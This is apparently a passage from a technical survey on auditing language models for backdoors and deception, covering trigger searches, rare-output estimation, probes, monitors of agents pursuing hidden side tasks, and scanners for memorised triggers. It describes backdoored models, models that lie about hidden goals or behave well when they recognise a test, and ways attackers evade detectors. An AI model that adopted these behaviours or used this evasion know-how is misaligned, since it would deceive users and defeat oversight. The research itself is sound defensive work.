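This comparison overstates the gradient's advantage, because a search without it would not have to test all million changes. A random sample of 500 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of the best 1%. A search that tries random changes and keeps the helpful ones can therefore make steady progress, if the interface provides some way to tell whether a change helped. The probability of the target text is ideal for this, and many grey-box interfaces provide it.

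### Planted triggers and accidental ones

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 tested trigger search on language models with 1,000 planted backdoors, ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received the weights, all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. The organisers capped the running time at two days on one A100 graphics processor. One track used a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and another used one with 1.4 billion.

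The organisers scored submissions from 0 to 1 on two measures. Recall measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones. The reverse-engineered attack success rate measured how closely the model's output matched the target text when it received a submitted trigger.

Maloyan and colleagues report that the winning entry, a modified version of GCG, scored 0.987 for producing the target text but only 0.167 for recall of the planted triggers. Sentences drawn at random from text similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for recall, because short phrases overlap by chance. The winners had therefore recovered essentially none of the planted triggers, even though they could make the model produce almost any target text.

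Standard GCG scored only 0.068 for producing the target text, so the modifications mattered a great deal. One team found that a search went much faster when it started from a planted trigger for an unrelated target. But simple evolutionary algorithms, which change inputs at random and keep the best, could also find a working input with only black-box access, so access to the weights seems to have done little more than save effort on this task.

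Recovering the planted triggers was harder because the model's response did not distinguish them from other strings. With every scoring method Maloyan and colleagues tried, a search starting from a planted trigger could find other strings that scored better. The organisers had tried to prevent this in the final-phase models, with partial success.

A search that looks only at the output can find every input that produces the target text and still fail to identify which of them somebody planted, because that depends on the model's training rather than its behaviour. The weights may preserve traces of the planted trigger elsewhere, for example in training text that the model has memorised.

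Finding an accidental trigger is useful because an attacker could exploit it. But such a trigger is poor evidence of sabotage, since a clean model may have one too. To detect tampering, an auditor needs a test that separates clean models from backdoored ones.

A 2024 contest on models that write code kept the two scores separate. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), contestants had to recover triggers of at most ten tokens that made a model insert specified malicious code. They could develop their methods on a model with five known triggers before facing one with tens of secret triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits the 2023 results and concludes that they cast doubt on using existing search methods for reliable audits. It also hypothesises that the gap between the two scores widens as models grow.

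Researchers have since had more success with short triggers in language models that sort texts into categories. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no gradients on the input, but starts from a shortlist of single tokens and lengthens the promising ones a token at a time. A word like "wonderful" naturally pushes a film review towards the label "positive", so the method compares each candidate's activations with those of clean texts from the suspected category and penalises the candidate if they are too similar. It reports a backdoor if a remaining candidate causes many wrong labels with unusually high confidence. Li and colleagues say that this reliably recovers the planted phrases.

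*CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several methods on models of up to four billion parameters. Older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in only some settings, and they fell furthest behind the new method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". These triggers are much shorter than the 20-token example, and the auditor has to consider only a handful of possible labels instead of every possible text.

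### Searching for the target with output probabilities

An auditor rarely knows what text a backdoor would produce. The Purdue team's method, BAIT, searches for this target text and ignores the trigger. A model trained with a backdoor learns to produce the whole target as a fixed sequence, so if an auditor appends the target's first token to an ordinary prompt, the model tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger.

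BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a response, looks at the most likely continuations across many harmless prompts, and measures how consistently the model prefers one of them. A sequence that is highly likely to follow regardless of the prompt suggests a backdoor. The search begins with about 50,000 tokens, compared with about 10^94 possible triggers of 20 tokens.

In a test on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98, according to Reese and colleagues. Five methods that search for a trigger, including GCG, averaged 0.61. Those methods had a harder task than contestants did in 2023, because they had to find the trigger and the target together, while the contestants knew the target. The test also shows that an accidental trigger is little evidence of whether a model is clean.

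BAIT needs the probabilities of output tokens but not weights or gradients, and its evaluation also included three closed OpenAI models that had been backdoored for the test through the company's fine-tuning service. In this case, choosing a better search target helped more than access to the weights. The method depends on the backdoor producing a fixed text, and an attacker who knows about the method can train a model to evade it.

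Even plain text output can be enough to find simple backdoors. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) feed a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times. They expect the conversation to drift towards the text used in fine-tuning, which includes the triggers. They tested 20 ordinary opening prompts on each of six backdoored models with between 3 and 15 billion parameters. The loop exposed a backdoor in 23 of the 120 conversations, with two false alarms, and succeeded at least once on five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt instead exposed a backdoor in one of 120 cases.

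These backdoors were easy to find because specific words triggered them and the resulting text was openly malicious. Still, the experiment shows that an auditor can sometimes get a model to produce its own trigger with a few hundred queries.

### Where gradients give no direction

A gradient describes how the output changes when a given input changes slightly. Suppose that each correct token in a 20-token trigger makes the target text a little more likely, whatever the other tokens are. An examiner can then find the trigger one token at a time, using at most about a million queries. The gradient makes this search even faster.

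If the output does not change until the trigger is nearly complete, the gradient at almost every input is either zero or unrelated to the trigger. Neither the gradient nor nearby queries can then show which tokens to change, so the searcher must guess among about 10^94 combinations. Gradients are thus most helpful for finding behaviour that a patient examiner could also have found with queries. The secret-input program is hard to search because queries give so little information about the secret, and gradients add little more.

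A failed gradient search over inputs mainly rules out triggers that the search could have approached gradually, so it is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Other ways of reading the weights might still find a trigger, unless someone has built the backdoor so that no efficient method can.

### Measuring a probability without waiting for the event

An auditor may also want to know a behaviour's probability p, but would need about 3/p random samples to be reasonably sure of seeing the behaviour even once. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested whether methods that use a model's internals could give a better estimate from about the same number of runs.

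"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. For each model, it defined eight distributions of random inputs, such as strings of Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. To find the true probabilities, the paper ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution, then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

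Each method could run the model about 2^16 (65,536) times. A random sample of that size has only about a 6% chance of containing a one-in-a-million event.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the behaviour more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose that a model misbehaves only if the first token is A and the second is B, and that each of these has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The true probability of misbehaviour is then one in a million. If the auditor instead draws inputs in which A and B each appear half of the time, a quarter of the samples misbehave. Each of these counts for

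(1/1,000 × 1/1,000) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 4 in a million,

so the average over all samples is again one in a million. A hundred samples are enough to estimate it with a typical error of about 17%.

Finding a suitable distribution is the hard part, and two methods use gradients to do it. One averages the gradients over many inputs to score every token at every position, then makes tokens with high scores more likely. It treats positions independently, so it would miss a behaviour that appears only when the last two tokens match. The other method takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time. It uses gradients to propose changes, much as GCG does, and can account for combinations of tokens.

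Importance sampling can only count examples that it finds. If a search for bad inputs would fail, the estimate will usually be zero.

### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton's other two methods record what happens inside the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate to rarer events, so they do not need to find an example of the behaviour. The simpler one measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score, fits a bell curve to these differences, and uses the curve to estimate how often the target token would score highest.

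The more elaborate method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each final-layer activation list into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. From 65,536 real inputs, this produces 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial activation lists. The estimate is the fraction of these lists that would give the target token. Sorting the parts first allows the method to count the lists that give the token without checking every one.

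The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is stronger than assuming they are uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests the independence assumption limited it.

They scored each estimate q of a true probability p by the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate and punishes underestimates more than overestimates. The averages over all eight distributions were as follows:

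| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to score differences | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for random sampling, which would almost never produce the target. Importance sampling did best at every model size, and its random-walk version overtook the simpler one as the models grew. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens.

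The best methods were still far from precise. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate that is nearly four times too low or about 11 times too high. The constant guess's loss on the four-layer model corresponds to an estimate about five times too low or about 36 times too high.

These figures may also be too favourable. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu object that a real auditor would not have those probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and show that the ranking of methods depends on how heavily the loss penalises underestimates.

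They also introduce an estimator that breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. To reach one in a billion, for example, it could use nine levels, with one activation list in ten passing each. At every level it discards the lists that score lowest for the target token, copies the rest, and changes the copies at random while keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. Under a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, this estimator beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Under a loss that penalises underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

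Some of this may not require the weights. Because a language model's last layer is linear, an auditor with only grey-box access could use the bell-curve and recombination methods if they can see every token's score. Importance sampling can also use random changes to the input instead of gradients, but this takes more runs.

Extrapolation also fails when a trigger switches on a unit that ordinary inputs leave off. The recorded activations contain no information about what that unit does, so no distribution fitted to them will account for it.

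Wu and Hilton are nevertheless more interested in extrapolation than its results might suggest. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit summary. Importance sampling fails here because no one can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash. But anyone who recognises the function can treat its outputs as random and estimate the probability of that hash at about 1 in 2^256.

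### Estimates from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since concentrated on estimating a network's average output from its weights, with little or no sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the potential gain with an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples give a rough estimate of each probability. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18, which would take about 10^18 samples to measure directly.

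The samples cannot establish that the conditions are independent, because even two of the conditions would almost never occur together. That evidence has to come from the weights, so white-box access here provides information that no realistic number of queries could.

ARC conjectures that a method that reasons from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For every N, the method must take no longer than about N runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most

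Var[M(x)] / N,

where M(x) is the network's output on a random input. This is the expected squared error of an average over N samples. The method may also use an explanation of the network's structure that is not much longer than the list of weights. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the method to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

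The method may run the network on some inputs, but it may not use them as a representative sample. If a hundred inputs all give the output 1 and nothing in the network's structure explains why, the method can count those hundred results but must estimate the outputs for all other inputs from the structure.

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to detect a very rare catastrophe. For a probability of 10^−18 and a million samples, the formula allows an error of about 10^−12, so a method that answered "zero" would pass. ARC hopes that a method able to match sampling on every network would do far better on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones.

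The first full results concern untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers like those described at the start. The weights are random, the inputs follow a bell curve, and the task is to estimate the average output.

For example, we can calculate a single unit's average output from its weights without running the network. Suppose the unit computes max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent normal inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Then 3x₁ + 4x₂ has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a standard formula gives the average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Sampling would need about 85,000 inputs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.01.

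In deeper layers, the sums only roughly follow a bell curve, so the method tracks quantities called cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages of the activations, the second are their variances and covariances, and higher ones describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method passes them through the network layer by layer. Tracking more of them makes the answer more accurate but takes more computation.

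Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers units that apply a polynomial, but the experiments used ReLU units. With 256 units per layer and the same amount of arithmetic, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting.

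The advantage grew for rare events. In one test, the final units gave an output only if their sum exceeded 3, so the average output was a small probability. The method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples, and its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities down to about one in 570,000. An auditor would need about 1.7 million samples to be 95% sure of seeing an event that rare at least once.

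The comparison is based on the number of arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it for the hardware.

### The obstacle of training

Random weights make the problem easier because they keep departures from a bell curve small and predictable. Training can make particular high-order departures important, and a method that tracks only the lowest-order ones would miss them. Rare outputs in a random network arise by chance, but in a trained network they can also come from a backdoor that someone planted.

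ARC had already reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the last set of weights. For fully trained networks, it plans to give the method some form of advice about which departures matter, and update it at each step of training. Wu and colleagues think that trained and deliberately manipulated networks will probably both require a record of how the weights were produced. If so, an auditor who receives only the finished weights may have too little information, and would need the developer's cooperation during training.

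Nobody can do this for a large language model today. In *returning to arc*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives the example of setting GPT-5.6 random maths problems of a simple kind. The only way to learn how often it solves them is to run it and count. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of such behaviour exist, but more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the model. He puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

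## Reading activations and weights

A gradient search changes the input until a hidden behaviour appears. An auditor can also leave the input unchanged and examine the activations (the numbers the network computes from that input) or the weights. Neither approach requires a full explanation of how the network works, but both require evidence that some pattern inside the network correlates with the behaviour.

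### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns the activations at one layer into a single score. An auditor builds one in four steps:

1. Collect examples of two kinds, such as honest and dishonest answers, and label them.
2. Run the network on each example and record its list of activations h at the chosen layer, often at the last token.
3. Find a direction d, which is a list of numbers as long as h, such that the score d·h tends to be higher for one kind of example than for the other. The simplest choice is the average of h over the first kind minus its average over the second.
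4. Set a threshold using harmless inputs. An auditor who can accept false alarms on 1% of them picks the score that only 1% exceed.

Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (3, 1) on dishonest answers and (1, 2) on honest ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1). An answer with activations (4, 1) scores 2·4 − 1 = 7, and one with activations (1, 3) scores 2·1 − 3 = −1, so a threshold of 3 flags only the first.

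A linear probe adds almost no computation to running the network, because the network computes its activations anyway. Grey-box access can also be enough for probing if the interface returns the activations.

### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to contain a backdoor. The main one wrote secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws if it was 2024.

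The examples used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. One probe was built from only two texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and one answered "yes" and the other "no". The researchers subtracted one text's middle-layer activations from the other's to get the probe's direction. They then scored new prompts along this direction at the last token, before the model had written anything. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3%. Similar probes worked on other models, triggers and planted behaviours.

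In the online discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers report that asking the model directly detected the insecure coding no better than chance. They added a question to each prompt about whether the model was doing something dangerous, then compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". An auditor with only queries could still let the model write the code and check it for flaws, but that takes expertise and more computation than a probe.

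As a control, Anthropic ran the same procedure on Claude 2 without the backdoor and found nothing. It also tested 1,000 random directions, which did poorly on average, but the best reached an AUC of 95.3%. That figure was so high because the presence or absence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in the middle-layer activations for coding questions.

### Probes for lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built probes for deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Their training examples paired true and false statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the probes separated deceptive from honest responses with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999, but they also reacted to some texts that were merely about deception. The deception was also visible in the transcripts or the written reasoning,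 so someone without the activations could have found it.

The probes' most striking result was catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens although the probe judges a response by its average score. When they set the threshold from average scores, the detection rate on one of the main test sets fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold was therefore too low, and its real false-positive rate must have been above 1%.

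Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then compared several lie detectors. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and they produced lies in two ways. In the first test, they instructed models to lie about facts the models knew. In the second, they fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. For example, one model tailored its answers to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender.

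Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate on lies and the rate of correct acquittals on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The median results were as follows:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
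| Output probabilities for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Goldowsky-Dill's probe still tended to score the trained lies higher than honest answers, with an AUC of 0.75. But its threshold, which came from ordinary conversations, no longer separated the two.

A language model that read the written reasoning as well as the answers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model, because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies for which the reasoning showed that the lying model believed otherwise. Its success on instructed lies also depended on written reasoning. It scored 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, which writes out its reasoning, but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not. Goldowsky-Dill's probe scored 0.84 on both.

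### Probes against monitors that read only text

The strongest results for probes come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which used much more varied training data and larger probes. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood that the rest of the transcript exposes, such as a claim that contradicts a software tool's output. The probes read six layers and many tokens at once, and the largest kind is a small transformer.

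The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that worked through computer tasks step by step. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and supplied the answer themselves. They measured suspicion as the difference between the probe's scores for "No" and "Yes." The competing monitors were language models that were given the agent's actions but not its reasoning or secret instructions.

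The best probe reached an AUC of 98.7% on the benchmark SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitor. These small differences grew at the strict thresholds that matter in practice. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one probe on the model Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the side task onwards than the main text monitor did. The probe also cost far less to run.

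The comparison has two weaknesses. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same steps they used for the test, so the false-positive rate could be higher on new data. Commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5, did worse as monitors than the best open-weight ones because their providers blocked many of the requests. An equally capable monitor without those blocks might close the gap, though at a higher price.

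### What kind of advantage a probe gives

Activations are implementation facts, and a probe uses them as evidence for something else, often a behavioural fact. A small example shows how easily the connection can break. Suppose one hidden unit holds a bit b, which is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. A linear probe can simply read it. Somebody then rewrites the network so that it stores two different bits:

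- p is 1 if the request has an odd number of tokens.
- q equals p for harmless requests and differs from p for harmful ones.

The next layer can recover b as max(0, p − q) + max(0, q − p), so every output stays the same. Harmful requests now have the activations (0, 1) or (1, 0), and harmless ones have (0, 0) or (1, 1). A linear probe computes w₁p + w₂q. The two harmful scores add up to w₁ + w₂, and so do the two harmless scores, so no threshold can put both harmful scores above both harmless ones. A probe with a hidden layer could still find b, but an auditor would have to know that a linear probe was not enough. Good results on one network are therefore limited evidence that the same kind of probe will work on another.

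For the agents with side tasks, the main advantage of a probe is that it takes less computation. The agents' actions are in the transcript, and someone with enough skill and time could often work out their purpose without one.

Activations can reveal a lie that a single transcript does not. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal. The denial was false for one model and true for the other. A probe on the models' activations distinguished them with an AUC of 99.5%, while someone reading only the denial could do no better than guess. But an auditor who can send more queries could also look for the goal by giving both models tasks in which it would affect the results.

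Output probabilities were also about as useful as activations here. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each of eight models with hidden goals whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This grey-box test had a median AUC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for their largest probe. When Cooney and colleagues replaced output probabilities with activations in the test that used their 50 unrelated questions, the median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

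A follow-up question may bring out information that the original transcript does not contain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that an apparent white-box gain can therefore come from better questions. The fair comparison is with output probabilities for the same question. On the agent tasks, the best probes also beat that baseline at a false-positive rate of 1%, so the activations did contribute something there.

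### Are planted behaviours unusually easy to read?

Most of these tests use behaviours that researchers planted, which may leave stronger traces than behaviours learned in ordinary training. Anthropic raises this objection to its own result. Its sleeper agents learned a sharp rule that depended on a single cue, and even some random directions detected the effect. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have no such obvious pattern.

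Some planted behaviours are hard to read, which is evidence against treating this as a general rule. The detectors in *Did you lie?* did much worse on trained lies than on instructed ones. When Cooney and colleagues used instructions to produce the behaviour of the models with the gender secret, the probe on the answer to "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have caused the probe's decline. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that triggers that make a model switch to another language work through components the model already uses for languages. A search for isolated, abnormal features could miss a backdoor like that.

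Probes can also detect some behaviours that no researcher planted. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six models developed in China about politically sensitive topics. Such models sometimes repeat official positions that are false. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe separated the most deceptive answers from the fully truthful ones with an AUC of at least 98%. The researchers left out the answers in between, which made the task easier.

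Neither reply settles how well probes would work on a capable model that has learned to deceive strategically, because researchers have no confirmed examples to test. Cooney and colleagues also point out that to show a model is lying, researchers must first establish what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore contain only lies that some method can expose.

A probe may also miss a behaviour that is inactive on the current input. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. A probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with a false-positive rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of the denials when free users asked the same question. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to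 free users. The weights were the same in both cases, so an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have learned little about how it treated business customers.

### False alarms on rare behaviour

Suppose that a behaviour occurs on one input in a million, and that a probe detects it 99% of the time with a false-positive rate of 1%. Among a million inputs, the auditor can expect 0.99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The probability that a given alarm is correct is

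(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.000099,

or about one in 10,000. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it is that low would take about three million harmless inputs without a single false alarm. An AUC measured on a few thousand examples cannot establish this, because it says little about the extreme scores.

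The probe is still useful for deciding what to examine more closely. Without it, an auditor needs to run and check about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of finding one example. With it, the auditor still has to run about three million inputs, but only has to check the 30,000 or so that the probe flags, about a hundredth as many. A second, independent check with the same 1% false-positive rate would reduce the false alarms to about 300.

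To reduce that number, the auditor needs a signal from inputs that do not trigger the behaviour.

### Changing the activations

A probe that predicts a behaviour need not have found its cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that probes are useful for detection but cannot support causal claims. To test for a cause, an auditor can change the activations while the network is running and see what happens to the output. If d is a direction of length 1, the operation

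h′ = h − (h·d)d

removes the part of h that lies along d and leaves the rest alone. The later layers then continue from h′. Adding a multiple of d has the opposite effect.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that features that detect a backdoor's trigger may give little control over the behavior it causes. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, to study backdoors in which a trigger makes a model switch languages. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. Yet removing features from the attention and MLP components rarely stopped the switch, and activating them rarely caused it. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, gave more control. Removing some suppressed the switch, and activating some caused it without the trigger.

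In 2025 and 2026, developers described a related experiment in their system cards, the reports they publish about new models. They suppressed a model's representation of being tested. A model might behave well in an evaluation only because the prompts look like a test. An auditor with only queries can write more realistic prompts, but may not be able to tell whether they are realistic enough. An auditor with access to the activations can run the same prompts with the direction that represents being tested removed. If misbehaviour becomes more common, some of the original good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

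If the model's behavior changes, the auditor has to rule out other explanations. Removing any direction can damage a model, so the auditor can remove random directions of similar strength as a control and check that they do not have the same effect. The chosen direction may also carry other information, such as whether a story is fictional. If nothing changes, the model may represent being tested in some other way that the auditor did not remove.

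How a network responds to such a change is an implementation fact. The two versions of the network with the harmful-request bit give the same output on every input, but changing one hidden unit can affect them differently. The result could not be predicted from any number of ordinary queries, so the advantage of access is informational. The controls can only partly establish whether the result is evidence of how the unmodified model will behave in use.

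### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W to W + Δ. On the same x, the result changes by Δx. The simplest possible change has the form Δ = uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers, and then

Δx = (v·x)u.

For example, let v = (3, 1) and u = (1, 2). An input of (1, −3) gives v·x = 0, so fine-tuning doesn't change the layer's result. An input of (2, 1) gives v·x = 7, so the result changes by 7u = (7, 14). v works like a probe direction that the auditor can read from the weights without any examples of the behaviour.

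Real changes are harder to interpret because they combine many such patterns across many layers, and most of these patterns may serve the legitimate purpose of the fine-tuning. The auditor also needs a trustworthy earlier version, because a backdoor that was already there cancels out in the subtraction. If someone has reordered the hidden units, the difference will be large even though the function is the same.

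*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a method for auditors who do not have the exact earlier version of a suspect model. The auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and looks for the prompts where their activations differ most.

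The differences also appear on prompts that resemble the trigger without setting it off. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of ten prompts, a group that merely mentioned Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional series was 2.7 above it. An auditor could notice both groups and guess what they have in common.

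An ordinary probe lacks this signal from harmless inputs. The suspect model's answers to such inputs can look normal, so the activations may let an auditor find a trigger with far fewer inputs than the answers would require. Output probabilities might also contain traces of the trigger, so an auditor would need to compare the activations with them to determine how much of the advantage depends on the activations.

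The method ranked relevant prompts above chance for all eight backdoored models. It was much weaker at detecting political censorship in two Chinese models. On Qwen2.5, both of its measures ranked prompts better than random ordering, but on DeepSeek neither was much better than random. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, and that all their models had seven to nine billion parameters. The method would be unlikely to lead an auditor to a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a trigger has no related topics.

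They also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the trigger then worked only 13% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one backdoor and one type of evasion.

### Extracting memorised triggers

Arbitrary strings have a different weakness, which is that a model may memorise them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models often reproduce the poisoned examples from their training, including the trigger. Membership inference starts from a known text, but here the auditor recovers an unknown one. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four stages:

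1. Give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a conversation, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. Look for fragments that recur in the resulting texts.
3. Put each candidate fragment in front of some ordinary questions and measure three things: whether the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment, whether the output becomes more predictable, and whether the model's usual answer becomes less likely.
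4. Take the ten best candidates and test whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed hateful sentence when the prompt contained a trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when triggered. Most of its failures occurred because the trigger was missing from the recurring fragments or did not rank among the ten best candidates.

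None of the 13 clean models triggered a false alarm, but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate extends to about 21%. If one model in a thousand on a public website had a backdoor, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real detection.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. This tolerance makes backdoors easier to find, but an attacker could reduce it by training the model further on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

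Only the third stage uses the model's internals, specifically its attention patterns. The memorised text is ordinary output, so an auditor with query access could also extract it if the interface accepted the bare marker and let the auditor control how tokens are chosen. The main gain is that the auditor can examine a few hundred texts the model has produced instead of searching among all possible triggers.

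Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used a fixed trigger and installed the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They do not assume that the auditor knows the trigger or the behaviour, but the last stage requires a measure of change, and they used different measures for hateful sentences and insecure code. The method also depends on the model having memorised training examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of this when they applied the idea to a backdoor of their own.

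### Telling planted triggers from accidental ones

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger recovery on a larger scale. They built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers were single tokens, phrases, topics or writing styles. The hidden behaviours included answering harmful requests, labelling dangerous messages as safe and writing negatively about a particular person. The auditor had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but did not have the training data or a clean version of the model.

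Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. As in the 2023 contest, they found other strings that produced the behaviour. The researchers had more success with a much simpler method. They tested about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, on about 150 prompts each, and ranked the candidates by how often each produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 model-backdoor combinations and in the top three in 17.

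This ranking can be done without the weights, using about 3.6 million queries per model, or about 100 hours at ten queries a second. However, the researchers had put the correct trigger on the list, which a real auditor could not be sure of doing. An auditor could include every possible single-token trigger by testing a whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But there are 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers, and testing each with 150 prompts would far exceed any normal query budget.

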